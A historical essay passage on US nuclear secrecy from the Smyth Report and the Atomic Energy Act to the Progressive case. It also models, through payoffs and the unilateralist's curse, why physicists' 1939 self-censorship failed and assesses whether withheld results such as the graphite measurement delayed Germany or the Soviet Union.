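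Groves cut the metallurgy and chemistry because he thought an ordinary scientist could hardly do such work without materials that were impossible to get. Physicists anywhere could reconstruct the basic physics from papers published before the war. The government therefore released results that a rival was almost certain to find and withheld those that a rival would find only with great effort. This policy was more selective than wartime secrecy, which had treated even the word "uranium" as dangerous.

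Groves also asked Smyth to name more people. He feared that scientists and companies who felt cheated of credit would give away secrets when claiming it for themselves. Naming people worked only for those whose fields remained in the report after the cuts, and chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

After the Smyth Report was published, physicists returning to universities knew they could discuss anything in it. In the foreword, Groves told readers not to ask project members for more information and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained it without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Reporters had an official account to print, and security officers could treat any detail that wasn't in the report as a sign of a leak.

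Smyth had a different purpose. He wrote in his preface that citizens could not decide policy wisely unless they were informed, and that scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to them. In 1962 he still thought the published information was closer to the minimum a democracy needed than to the maximum desirable. He doubted that Congress could have debated civilian control of atomic energy had less been published.

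### The Atomic Energy Act and Restricted Data

After the war, Groves at first released almost nothing beyond the Smyth Report, because he expected Congress to pass a law soon. When the law was delayed, he asked Oppenheimer to suggest a temporary system. A committee of leading project scientists under Tolman met for several days in Pasadena and reported in November 1945. Wellerstein calls its report the foundation of all later policy on declassifying nuclear information. The committee recognised degrees of danger and proposed releasing particular documents instead of ruling on whole ideas.

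A scientist who wanted to publish wartime research now sent the article to a Declassification Office, which had an expert review it using a written guide. Breit's committee had worked in much the same way, but the Espionage Act backed the new reviewers' decisions.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and it took effect in January 1947. The act moved the bomb program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material, such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate power. All such data was restricted unless the government explicitly declassified it. The penalties for mishandling Restricted Data could include death.

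The law reversed the usual order of classification, in which information is open until an official decides that it should be secret. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until an official decides to release it. The advantage for the government is that a dangerous discovery cannot become public before anyone has noticed it, as neptunium had in 1940. But the law covered "all data" without specifying whose. During the war, officials had assumed that nuclear secrecy applied only to the government's own work. Many readers of the act concluded that it now also covered an idea a private citizen had at home.

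### Secrets that outsiders worked out

The Declassification Office faced this problem before the act passed. The nine University of Pennsylvania physicists who tried to deduce the bomb's design in 1945 had started from the Smyth Report and prewar papers. In 1946 they sent their manuscript to the War Department and asked it to confirm that they were free to publish. According to Wellerstein, Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, saw that reviewers could not mark the dangerous passages without telling the physicists which of their guesses were right. He recommended saying only that the book did not involve project work.

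Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. One of his officials explained that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to work out the idea for themselves. The physicists agreed to remove it, though nobody had shown that the law required them to. The new commission then wanted to recover 30 or 40 copies of the original version, but the publisher had lost the list of who had them. The book appeared in late 1948 and attracted almost no notice.

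William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the best argument for controlling such work. He suspected that clever outsiders could try out their guesses on friends from Los Alamos and learn which were correct from how the friends reacted. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". If he was right, the government could not always tell an independent deduction from a leak. But he had no evidence that the Pennsylvania group had done this, and the same suspicion could fall on any physicist who guessed well.

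The commission went further in 1950, when Hans Bethe, a leading Los Alamos physicist, wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew Bethe well, says nobody was more scrupulous about secrets. The commission still had several thousand copies destroyed because it thought an article on the subject by someone like Bethe was revealing in itself.

In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working for a private company, applied for patents on a way to produce fusion energy with lasers. Officials told him his work was classified. Scientists in the hydrogen bomb program had already had similar ideas, but because their work was secret, Brueckner could argue that he had invented his method independently and perhaps even first. He and the government eventually compromised.

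### The *Progressive* case

These people all gave way or came to terms, but in 1979 Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, did neither. He had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* in which he claimed to explain how hydrogen bombs work. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's powers, declared the article Restricted Data and went to court to stop its publication.

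The magazine argued that Morland had used publicly available information and that the First Amendment protected his right to publish. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance, since the public never sees what was withheld. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a temporary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war. Rabi had reasoned similarly about the 10% chance of a chain reaction.

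The appeal judges were more sceptical, doubting that the article could contain a secret if Morland had assembled it from readily available information. Before they ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case as moot. *The Progressive* published the article that November. Wellerstein concludes that the one attempt to use the act's broadest powers showed how weak their legal basis was.

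Another objection to those powers is that they apply to people who never promised secrecy, such as Morland and the Pennsylvania physicists. Government employees accept secrecy as a condition of the job and are told what to protect. Morland and the physicists could not look up the rules, because a full list of nuclear secrets would itself be secret. The law could therefore make careful reading a crime. It could also silence critics of secrecy such as the Pennsylvania group, who had written their book to show that secrecy was futile.

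Truman had given the government's basic reply in October 1945, when he told Congress that the bomb involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". On this view, an enemy can use a correct weapon design no matter who wrote it, so the author's employer is irrelevant. Officials could add that harmless facts may become dangerous when combined. Groves considered piecing such facts together a prime source of knowledge for every intelligence service.

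That reply is convincing when assembling the information is difficult and would save an enemy years of work. It is much less convincing when an activist without a security clearance has done it, because a foreign weapons laboratory could presumably do the same. Foreign readers also learn from a lawsuit that the author has come close to the truth. Bradbury had seen this in 1946, and for most of the Cold War the government followed his advice not to comment on private speculation.

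The *Progressive* case ended without settling the law. The government can still claim that privately produced information about nuclear weapons is secret. It last did so in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which calls the policy constitutionally questionable.

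## Whether scientists could have agreed to keep silent

Szilard's plan failed in 1939, but historians disagree about how close it came to working. Weart writes that the physicists came "within an inch of success". Badash and colleagues give reasons to expect such attempts to fail. Several laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time, and self-censorship works only if everyone who might publish cooperates.

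On 27 January 1939 John Dunning, a Columbia physicist whose group had just confirmed fission, noted that the group had agreed to keep the result "rigorously quiet" because of its international implications. The agreement was useless, because Bohr and Fermi had gone to Washington to announce the discovery. But the neutron measurements of March were much harder to make than Dunning's, so fewer laboratories could have broken an agreement to keep them secret.

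### A choice between two laboratories

The Paris and Columbia groups each had to decide whether to publish without knowing what the other would do. The table scores the possible outcomes on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | Columbia withholds | Columbia publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Paris withholds | Paris 4, Columbia 4 | Paris 0, Columbia 3 |
| Paris publishes | Paris 3, Columbia 0 | Paris 2, Columbia 2 |

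These scores are based on the assumption that both laboratories care more about keeping the result from Germany than about getting credit. If only one laboratory publishes, it gets the credit but Germany can read the result, and the other laboratory gets neither credit nor secrecy.

Paris does better to withhold if Columbia withholds (4 against 3), but better to publish if Columbia publishes (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If Paris thinks Columbia will withhold with probability *q*, withholding is worth 4*q* to Paris and publishing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so withholding is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Two laboratories that both want secrecy will therefore publish if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to withhold.

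A laboratory that thought a bomb was remote would value shared silence less. If it were worth only 2.5 to Paris, Paris would do better to publish whether or not Columbia did, and trust would make no difference. This may describe the French, who thought a bomb was many years away. However, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle in his April letter, as a physicist with the preferences in the first table would. But he had already published, so he gave up nothing by accepting.

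The Americans fit the first table better, since Fermi agreed to wait but changed his mind once Paris had published.

### What the French expected

The French had little reason to think the Americans were more than two-thirds likely to stay silent. Eight weeks had passed without the promised cable, and a mistaken news report suggested that Americans had already announced the main result.

No senior physicist had signed the telegram that finally reached Paris. The copy in Szilard's Joliot file says that "authors" had agreed to delay several papers, but it doesn't name Fermi, who was one of them and whose name would probably have mattered most.

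Joliot had also just seen how quickly rivals could match him. In the Nuclear Museum's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, recorded in 1964, Kowarski described watching Joliot demonstrate fission on 26 January 1939. When Kowarski congratulated him, Joliot said he was quite sure others had already made the same discovery. Frisch had indeed done so in Copenhagen, and by Kowarski's account physicists in four or five American laboratories repeated Frisch's experiment that same day. The race to find the neutrons was just as close. One of the two French experiments gave its result eight days before Fermi's, and the other eight days after.

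Some of the failure was bad luck. Fermi or Bohr could have written to Paris, and Szilard could have cabled in February that the Americans were still undecided. But Szilard had no agreement to report then, so he would have been asking the French to rely on a decision the Americans had not yet made. By the time Fermi first agreed to delay publication, around 19 March, the French note was already in print.

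### When any one laboratory can publish

An agreement to stay silent can also fail because its members disagree in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do good. The member with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often, even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average. They named this the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

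Suppose publishing a result would be harmful, and each of *N* laboratories independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the errors in the laboratories' estimates are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, *p* is about 16%. The chance of publication is then 29% with two laboratories, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

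One remedy is for each laboratory to consider that, if it alone wants to publish, the others' silence is evidence that it has judged the danger too low. In one version of the model, a laboratory on its own should publish whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two laboratories, each should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, also argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents alike.

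Another remedy is a vote that everyone promises to respect. Fermi accepted one in Washington, where Szilard and Teller outvoted him in favor of delay. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote in such cases. In 1939 the result depended on this, because Teller was not an author of either Columbia paper and a vote of the Columbia group alone would have favored publication. If all the laboratories had voted in early April, the supporters of delay would probably have won, but nobody could have made the Paris laboratory accept the result.

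Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the group may have a poor historical record, because much progress came from people who defied prevailing opinion. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, makes the same objection and adds that people already face strong pressure to conform. It treats weapons technology as an exception, where people widely understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals have little influence. But in 1939 leading physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was possible, and three well-meaning men in Paris decided for everyone by publishing. They also wanted credit and research money, which made them more likely to publish than a model of purely public-spirited scientists would predict.

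Some physicists kept quiet, or considered it, without any agreement. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that fission released more neutrons than it used, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb was a reason to speak, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, but this overstates his role, because George Thomson had already decided in spring 1939 to warn the British government. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass. He went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. More physicists were willing to consider silence than Szilard knew, but because each relied on his own judgement, any one of them could end it by changing his mind.

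### How many laboratories had to agree

If each of ten laboratories is 90% likely to comply with an agreement, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The table compares this with the chance for smaller groups. Its last column shows how likely each laboratory would have to be to comply for there to be an 80% chance that they all do.

| Laboratories | Chance that all comply, at 90% each | Reliability each needs for an 80% chance overall |
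|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 89% |
| 4 | 66% | 95% |
| 8 | 43% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 98% |

Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing the key experiment in March 1939. The experiment required ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and few laboratories had all three. This is good evidence that the scientists could have agreed to keep silent. The French and Fermi believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, so they greatly underestimated the chance that silence would hold.

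The true number was probably a little higher than two. Badash and colleagues quote an early February letter in which Lawrence reported that Luis Alvarez was looking for the neutrons at Berkeley. Rotblat was also working on the question. More laboratories could take the next steps once the first results were out. By April the plan extended to about eight: Columbia, Paris, Washington, Illinois, Berkeley, Manchester, Cambridge and Copenhagen.

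Silence also had to last. If a laboratory had a 90% chance of keeping silent in any given month, two laboratories would have only a 35% chance of both keeping silent for the five months from the telegram to the outbreak of war, because either could publish in any month.

Physicists outside the agreement could publish too. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, in Berlin, published a review of fission research in which he calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in an "exceedingly violent explosion". He drew on work from around the world, so he might have written a less alarming article if the Paris and Columbia groups had stayed silent. But even a less alarming article would have given them a reason to ask whether they still had a secret to keep.

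The calculations treat each decision as independent, but in practice the laboratories influenced one another, as Fermi's change of mind showed. That influence could also have favoured silence, since a letter from Bohr might have persuaded several laboratories at once.

### Making silence easier to bear

Szilard and his friends tried to reduce what a laboratory would lose by staying silent. They started with credit, which the journals' dated records would protect. In the payoff table, a laboratory that withholds while its rival publishes scores 0. If proof of priority raises that score to 1, a laboratory should stay silent when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 50%, rather than above 67%.

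Having a paper's date recorded in a journal's files did little to help a physicist who needed a job or a grant soon. Kowarski, for example, was 32 and living on two-thirds of a research scholarship and his pay as Joliot's part-time secretary. Szilard later proposed paying young physicists for their silence, which addressed this problem. Weart presumes Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

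If the pay were worth half a unit to a silent laboratory regardless of what its rival did, the threshold in the table would fall further, to one-quarter. But Szilard proposed the fund after the dispute with Paris was over, and an American fund would not have helped Kowarski.

Sharing manuscripts privately also made silence more attractive, because cooperating laboratories could still use one another's results. They could penalise anyone who broke the agreement by no longer sharing manuscripts with them, and Szilard had expected this to persuade Joliot. The penalty would work only if the other laboratories kept their results unpublished without him. Pegram released the Columbia papers within days of Joliot's refusal, so nobody found out whether Szilard was right.

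### Why silence held in 1940

A year later American physicists did withhold their papers, through Breit's committee. The war had made them take the danger more seriously, which raised the value of shared silence in the payoff table.

Because of the war, laboratories in the warring countries, including the competitors American physicists feared most, had also stopped publishing on fission. An American who held back a paper was therefore much less likely to see a Paris laboratory publish the same result. Soviet physicists could still publish, but Breit's plan did not need their consent because it had to work only in the United States.

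In 1939 any laboratory could break the silence by sending a paper to a willing journal. Under the 1940 plan, American authors still needed an editor to print their work, but editors who had doubts now consulted Breit's reviewers, so the most optimistic author could no longer decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something useful. With editors and six reviewers involved, the danger was now that physicists would publish too little. The Smyth Report states that Breit usually sent papers to every member of his subcommittee, but it gives no rule for settling disagreements.

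Breit also had official standing. He wrote to editors on behalf of the National Research Council, whereas Szilard and Weisskopf had approached the physicists in Paris as private individuals. An editor who knew little about uranium could reasonably defer to the council.

Szilard's failed campaign also helped Breit's later plan. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers. Tate, Wigner and Pegram had all dealt with Szilard's plan before they worked with Breit's.

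### What would settle the question

One failure is weak evidence about whether agreement was possible. Suppose a historian considers it equally likely that silence depended on two laboratories, with an 81% chance of success, or on ten, with a 35% chance. The plan had a 19% chance of failing in the first case and a 65% chance in the second. Learning only that the plan failed should raise the historian's probability for the second case from 50% to about 77%.

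Historians can't tell from 1940 alone why secrecy succeeded, because war, the editors' role, official backing and the restriction to one country were all present at once. To separate their effects, they would need several similar cases with only some of these conditions, such as an international agreement in peacetime with official support. The 1974 pause in some genetic research is a partial comparison, but the biologists involved did not face an approaching war.

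Better evidence of the French scientists' reasons would also help, since those reasons are known mainly from later recollections. Szilard came closest to repeating the 1939 attempt at an agreement when he drafted wartime letters to Joliot in April 1940, but their correspondence file contains no reply.

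## Whether secrecy slowed other countries

Withholding a result was useful only if it delayed another country. In 1945 nobody could say how long secrecy had delayed other countries, but historians have since compared the withheld papers with the German project's secret reports and with Soviet accounts of spying. The delay varied greatly from one secret to another. German physicists thought of making a bomb from an artificial element less than two months after Turner sent Szilard his plutonium paper, but they apparently never realised that a bomb depends on fast neutrons.

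### The letters to Berlin

Weart attributes the start of official fission research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to the French estimate of 22 April 1939. In Germany, there was little time for the estimate to have had that effect. It appeared in *Nature* on a Saturday, and Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, dated his letter to the War Office the following Monday, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002). Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the education ministry after hearing a talk by his assistant, Wilhelm Hanle. The ministry passed the letter to Abraham Esau, the official responsible for physics, who held a meeting of experts on 24 April, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). If that date is right, Joos almost certainly wrote before the estimate appeared.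 Ord puts the meeting on 29 April, which would have left a week for Joos to read the article and for officials to gather the experts.

The first French note, which reported on 18 March that fission releases neutrons, is a more likely cause of German interest. According to Popp and de Klerk, Erich Schumann, the head of research at German Army Ordnance, responded to that news by telling his staff to collect everything published on fission. Szilard and Weisskopf sent their telegram to Paris only on 31 March, so a French promise not to publish would have come too late to keep the news from him.

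Harteck also wanted funding, a motive that secrecy could not remove. In 1967 he said he had written because pure science got no support in Germany at the time and "the War Office had the money". The army did not send him a favourable answer until 22 August. If the French had stayed silent for a few more weeks, Harteck might have written later, but this would probably not have delayed the German project, because the army took it over in earnest only when war was about to begin.

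### The graphite measurement

The most famous claim about secrecy and the German project concerns graphite. In Weart's version, German physicists measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, got a figure that was much too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If Anderson and Fermi had published their much lower figure in 1940, Weart wrote, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

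Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe for the choice of heavy water. He said air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment, and many histories repeated his claim.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They translated 13 documents, most of them secret reports from the German project. They then recalculated both countries' wartime measurements with modern values and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer.

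Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, as if the nucleus were a target. For carbon they measure this area in millibarns, and a good moderator has a small one. Bothe and Jensen put a neutron source inside a tightly packed sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbed them. They could then calculate the absorption from

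σ<sub>a</sub> = 1 / (3 × *N*<sup>2</sup> × σ<sub>s</sub> × *L*<sup>2</sup>)

where *L* is the typical distance the neutrons spread, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σ<sub>s</sub> is the target area for a neutron to bounce off a carbon nucleus. Bothe measured *L* as 36 centimetres, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. But he took σ<sub>s</sub> to be 4 barns, following a measurement made at Columbia in 1935, while the modern value is 4.93. Fermi relied on the same measurement, so both countries overestimated absorption by roughly a fifth.

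Bothe's figure covered the carbon and its impurities together. To separate their contributions, he burned some of the graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns and seemed to leave 7.5 for the carbon itself. Another physicist in the project, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that neutrons could not multiply in a reactor if the figure was above 7.8. Bothe's result was uncertain by 1 millibarn either way, so the true value could have been above or below that limit. He concluded that even the best industrial carbon was hardly usable.

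The ash test misled Bothe because the graphite contained boron, much of which escaped when the graphite burned. Boron absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon, and Bothe counted the absorption by the boron missing from the ash as absorption by carbon. Scientists did not fully understand how boron escapes until the 1950s.

Fermi had run into the same problem about two weeks earlier. He burned graphite from the Speer Carbon Company and found an absorption of 0.53 millibarns from the ash, although its measured boron content implied 1.22. Szilard suspected that boron was evaporating during the burning. Like Bothe, Herbert MacPherson, the National Carbon Company physicist who had measured the boron, thought any such loss would be small. Neither side was confident about carbon that winter, and in February 1941 Szilard wrote that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising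 than graphite.

The table gives Park and colleagues' figures for the graphites the two countries tested. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

| Material | Absorption, wartime figure (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities as boron, corrected (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
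| National Carbon, ordinary grade (US) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| US Graphite (US) | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer (US) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, purified for the first reactor (US) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe had measured the Siemens graphite fairly well. When Park and colleagues simulated a sphere of carbon with the amount of boron that Hanle later found in it, they got almost exactly the corrected value. Air gaps cannot have mattered much, because even 1% of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns. The German graphite was worse because its impurities added about 4.5 millibarns of absorption, five times as much as those in the graphite made for Fermi's reactor.

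Most of that difference came from the raw material. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, the solid left after heating coal or petroleum, and petroleum coke is purer. In the winter of 1941–42, American physicists visiting Speer learned that the company used petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania, which contained unusually little boron. In May 1942 a test pile of improved Speer graphite came within half a percent of sustaining a chain reaction. National Carbon then made graphite from the same coke and raised the temperature of its furnaces from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C to drive off other impurities. Its last shipment arrived on 2 December, the day Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction.

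Germany had no such coke. Its imports of American petroleum coke stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was rational for a country in that position.

Their evidence considerably weakens the older claim but doesn't refute all of it. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi put the neutron absorption of pure carbon at 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.15, though Park and colleagues think errors in the method produced this figure by luck. A physicist who trusted it and then measured 9.2 millibarns in real graphite would have suspected impurities. Publication would therefore have given Bothe a good reason to doubt his ash test, and the Germans might have begun looking for purer graphite in 1940.

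But they had other reasons to look for impurities. Heisenberg had already predicted 3 millibarns from theory, and Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. When Army Ordnance reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and still considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Fermi's figure would have corrected the physics a little sooner, but Germany would still have lacked the coke to make purer carbon.

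Popp and de Klerk disagree that Germany had to abandon carbon. They cite letters from 1947 in which Siemens told Heisenberg that it could have made purer graphite. Park and colleagues reply that Siemens was probably thinking of hotter furnaces, which remove metals but not boron. Popp and de Klerk also cite a 1980 analysis by the reactor physicist Lothar Koester, who found that a reactor could have worked even with Bothe's high figure if the Germans had used more graphite. Park and colleagues appear to cite the same analysis as evidence that such a reactor would have been impractically large.

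Harteck never accepted that carbon was unsuitable. In the spring of 1940 he borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide to use as a moderator, but his colleagues lent him only 185 kilograms of uranium, and the experiment failed. Popp and de Klerk report a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction. If the calculation is right, Germany could have tested carbon thoroughly without Fermi's number, and keeping that number secret made even less difference.

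The secrecy may have misled Britain more than Germany. Ord writes that British physicists also mismeasured graphite and rejected it until the Americans told them of the mistake.

### Plutonium and the design of reactors

Withholding Turner's plutonium paper of 27 May 1940 gained very little time. On 17 July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist who worked closely with Heisenberg, completed a secret report for German Army Ordnance on nearly the same idea, an explosive element made in a reactor.

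Weizsäcker's report suggests that he reached the idea without seeing McMillan and Abelson's neptunium paper, which *Physical Review* had published on 15 June. They had inferred that neptunium, element 93, decays into plutonium, element 94, but Kant points out that Weizsäcker discussed only element 93. Popp and de Klerk trace his reasoning to the theory of fission that Bohr and John Wheeler had published in September 1939. American censors could not have prevented him from using that theory, because it had been in print for ten months.

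The neptunium paper helped the Germans soon afterwards. By Popp and de Klerk's account, the journal reached Berlin in July or August 1940, and physicists there learned from it that they wanted element 94, not 93. This contradicts Ord's statement that the countries that would have benefited most from the paper seem to have overlooked it. He is right about the Soviet Union, where physicists noticed the paper only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium.

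Others in Germany were close behind. Kurt Starke, a chemist in Berlin, discovered element 93 independently in 1940–41. Friedrich Houtermans, who had lived in the Soviet Union and now worked in a private laboratory outside the main project, predicted in 1941 that an element beyond 93 would undergo fission more readily. Germans could also learn from foreign journals other than *Physical Review*. Houtermans based his 1941 report on chain reactions entirely on published work, above all a Soviet article of 1940, according to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024).

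Schäfer (2013), in *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft*, calls the plutonium route a classic multiple discovery, which physicists on both sides of the Atlantic reached in a few steps within months. Weizsäcker later drafted a patent claim that named element 94 (plutonium) and described how to make it in a reactor. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) shows that by February 1942 Heisenberg could explain to senior officials how to obtain material for a bomb. A German wartime text quoted in *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb* credits Weizsäcker with the idea and describes element 94 as an explosive of "unimaginable force".

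The censors kept the laboratory results secret for much longer than the idea. APS News reports that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley sent *Physical Review* two letters on element 94 in January and March 1941, and that the journal did not print them until after the war. No German identified the element, but a lack of equipment explains this better than censorship does. Making a detectable sample required a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and the only substantial one in Germany did not start up until autumn 1944. Starke searched for the element with Joliot's cyclotron in occupied Paris in 1943–44 and found nothing.

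A less famous secret, the arrangement of uranium inside a reactor, may have delayed the Soviet Union more. In July 1939 Szilard realised that lumps of uranium spaced regularly through the moderator would work much better than an even mixture, because more neutrons would slow down before they met uranium-238. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures. They correctly assessed graphite as a moderator and published the result in 1940, but calculated that an even mixture would need enriched uranium (uranium with extra uranium-235), which nobody could yet make in quantity.

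The Soviet physicists held to this conclusion until 1943, when spies reported that the British and Americans were designing reactors for natural uranium. Once the physicists knew that a solution existed, they needed very little help to find it, and Ord writes that they found the regular arrangement almost immediately. They had missed it for about three years, although the German invasion of 1941 had halted much of their research.

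Germany is a weaker example. Heisenberg tested flat layers of uranium for years and did not try a regular lattice until February 1945. But Kurt Diebner's group in the same project had already suggested a lattice, and Popp and de Klerk explain that Heisenberg preferred layers because they made the calculations easier.

### Why feasibility was the largest secret

Soviet reactor work and German bomb work both depended on whether physicists and officials believed success was possible. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a member of Joliot's circle in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass. Early in 1940 Frisch and Peierls, then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "something like a pound or two". They sent their result to the British government rather than a journal. Someone who followed only the published literature would have thought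 a bomb too heavy to be useful.

Knowing the critical mass was not enough to estimate the cost of making bombs accurately. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, which Britain had set up to study the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls, estimated that a plant to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

The fact that a bomb was feasible was worth more than any single measurement, and it was the one secret a country could not keep once it had used the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb is worth four times what the project costs and a failed project is worth nothing. A government should then pay only if it thinks the chance of success is above 25%. One that puts the chance at 10% will refuse, and a more accurate measurement of carbon or plutonium may not change its mind. If another country explodes a bomb, the government's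 estimate rises to nearly 100%, and it will pay even though it has learned nothing about the design.

German officials decided against a large effort while they were still uncertain. Heisenberg had correctly advised them that a uranium bomb required almost pure uranium-235, and he thought producing it would take an enormous technical effort. Army Ordnance did not expect a bomb during the war, and by early 1942 it was handing the project to a civilian body. Popp and de Klerk estimate that Germany spent about $2 million in all on uranium research, a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

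Popp and de Klerk also argue that the German physicists deliberately avoided quick progress so that politicians would not become interested in a bomb. Other historians doubt this. Schäfer considers the story a legend that Weizsäcker started after the war, and he cites the patent claim as evidence against it. If Popp and de Klerk are right, secrecy abroad had little to do with the German failure. If Schäfer is right, the Germans wanted a bomb, and news that the Allies thought one feasible might have persuaded their government to pay for it.

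The German physicists' reactions to Hiroshima support the view that the feasibility of a bomb had stayed secret. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones, when the BBC reported the bombing. Heisenberg tried to work out the critical mass and got it badly wrong. Popp and de Klerk infer that he had never calculated it before. They and Ord agree that the Germans had not realized that a bomb needs fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split.

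That point was hard to rediscover. American physicists missed it for two years, until the British told them, so it is the best candidate for a withheld result that slowed Germany. But the Germans could have found part of it in a paper on fast neutrons that Peierls published in 1939. Kant notes that Heisenberg apparently didn't know of the paper when he wrote his first report for the army that December.

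### What the Soviet Union learned

American secrecy also revealed information to the Soviet Union. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron striking them. They announced this in *Physical Review*, and no American responded. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals and found that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

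Igor Golovin, a colleague of Soviet project director Igor Kurchatov, later recalled that the lack of any American response was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb. The quotation is third-hand, since JF Ptak Science Books takes it from a book by the American physicist Herbert York. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, two years before Flyorov's letter.

The American censors could hardly have avoided this, because readers could see which physicists had stopped publishing even though their findings were hidden. A steady supply of harmless papers under the same names might have concealed the change, but writing them would have taken up the physicists' time.

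By 1942 Stalin's government had better evidence of foreign bomb projects than the disappearance of fission papers from journals. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD committee's report. By early 1942 several spies had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. Flyorov's letter may have helped to win support for the Soviet project, but Soviet intelligence already knew his main conclusion.

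Spies delivered much more, according to Ord. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. The most detailed description of the plutonium bomb came in October 1945 from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team. Compartmentalization offered little protection against Fuchs, because he needed to know a great deal to do his job.

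Historians often estimate that spying gave the Soviet Union the bomb one to two years sooner. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the first American one. By this estimate, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly to five or six years.

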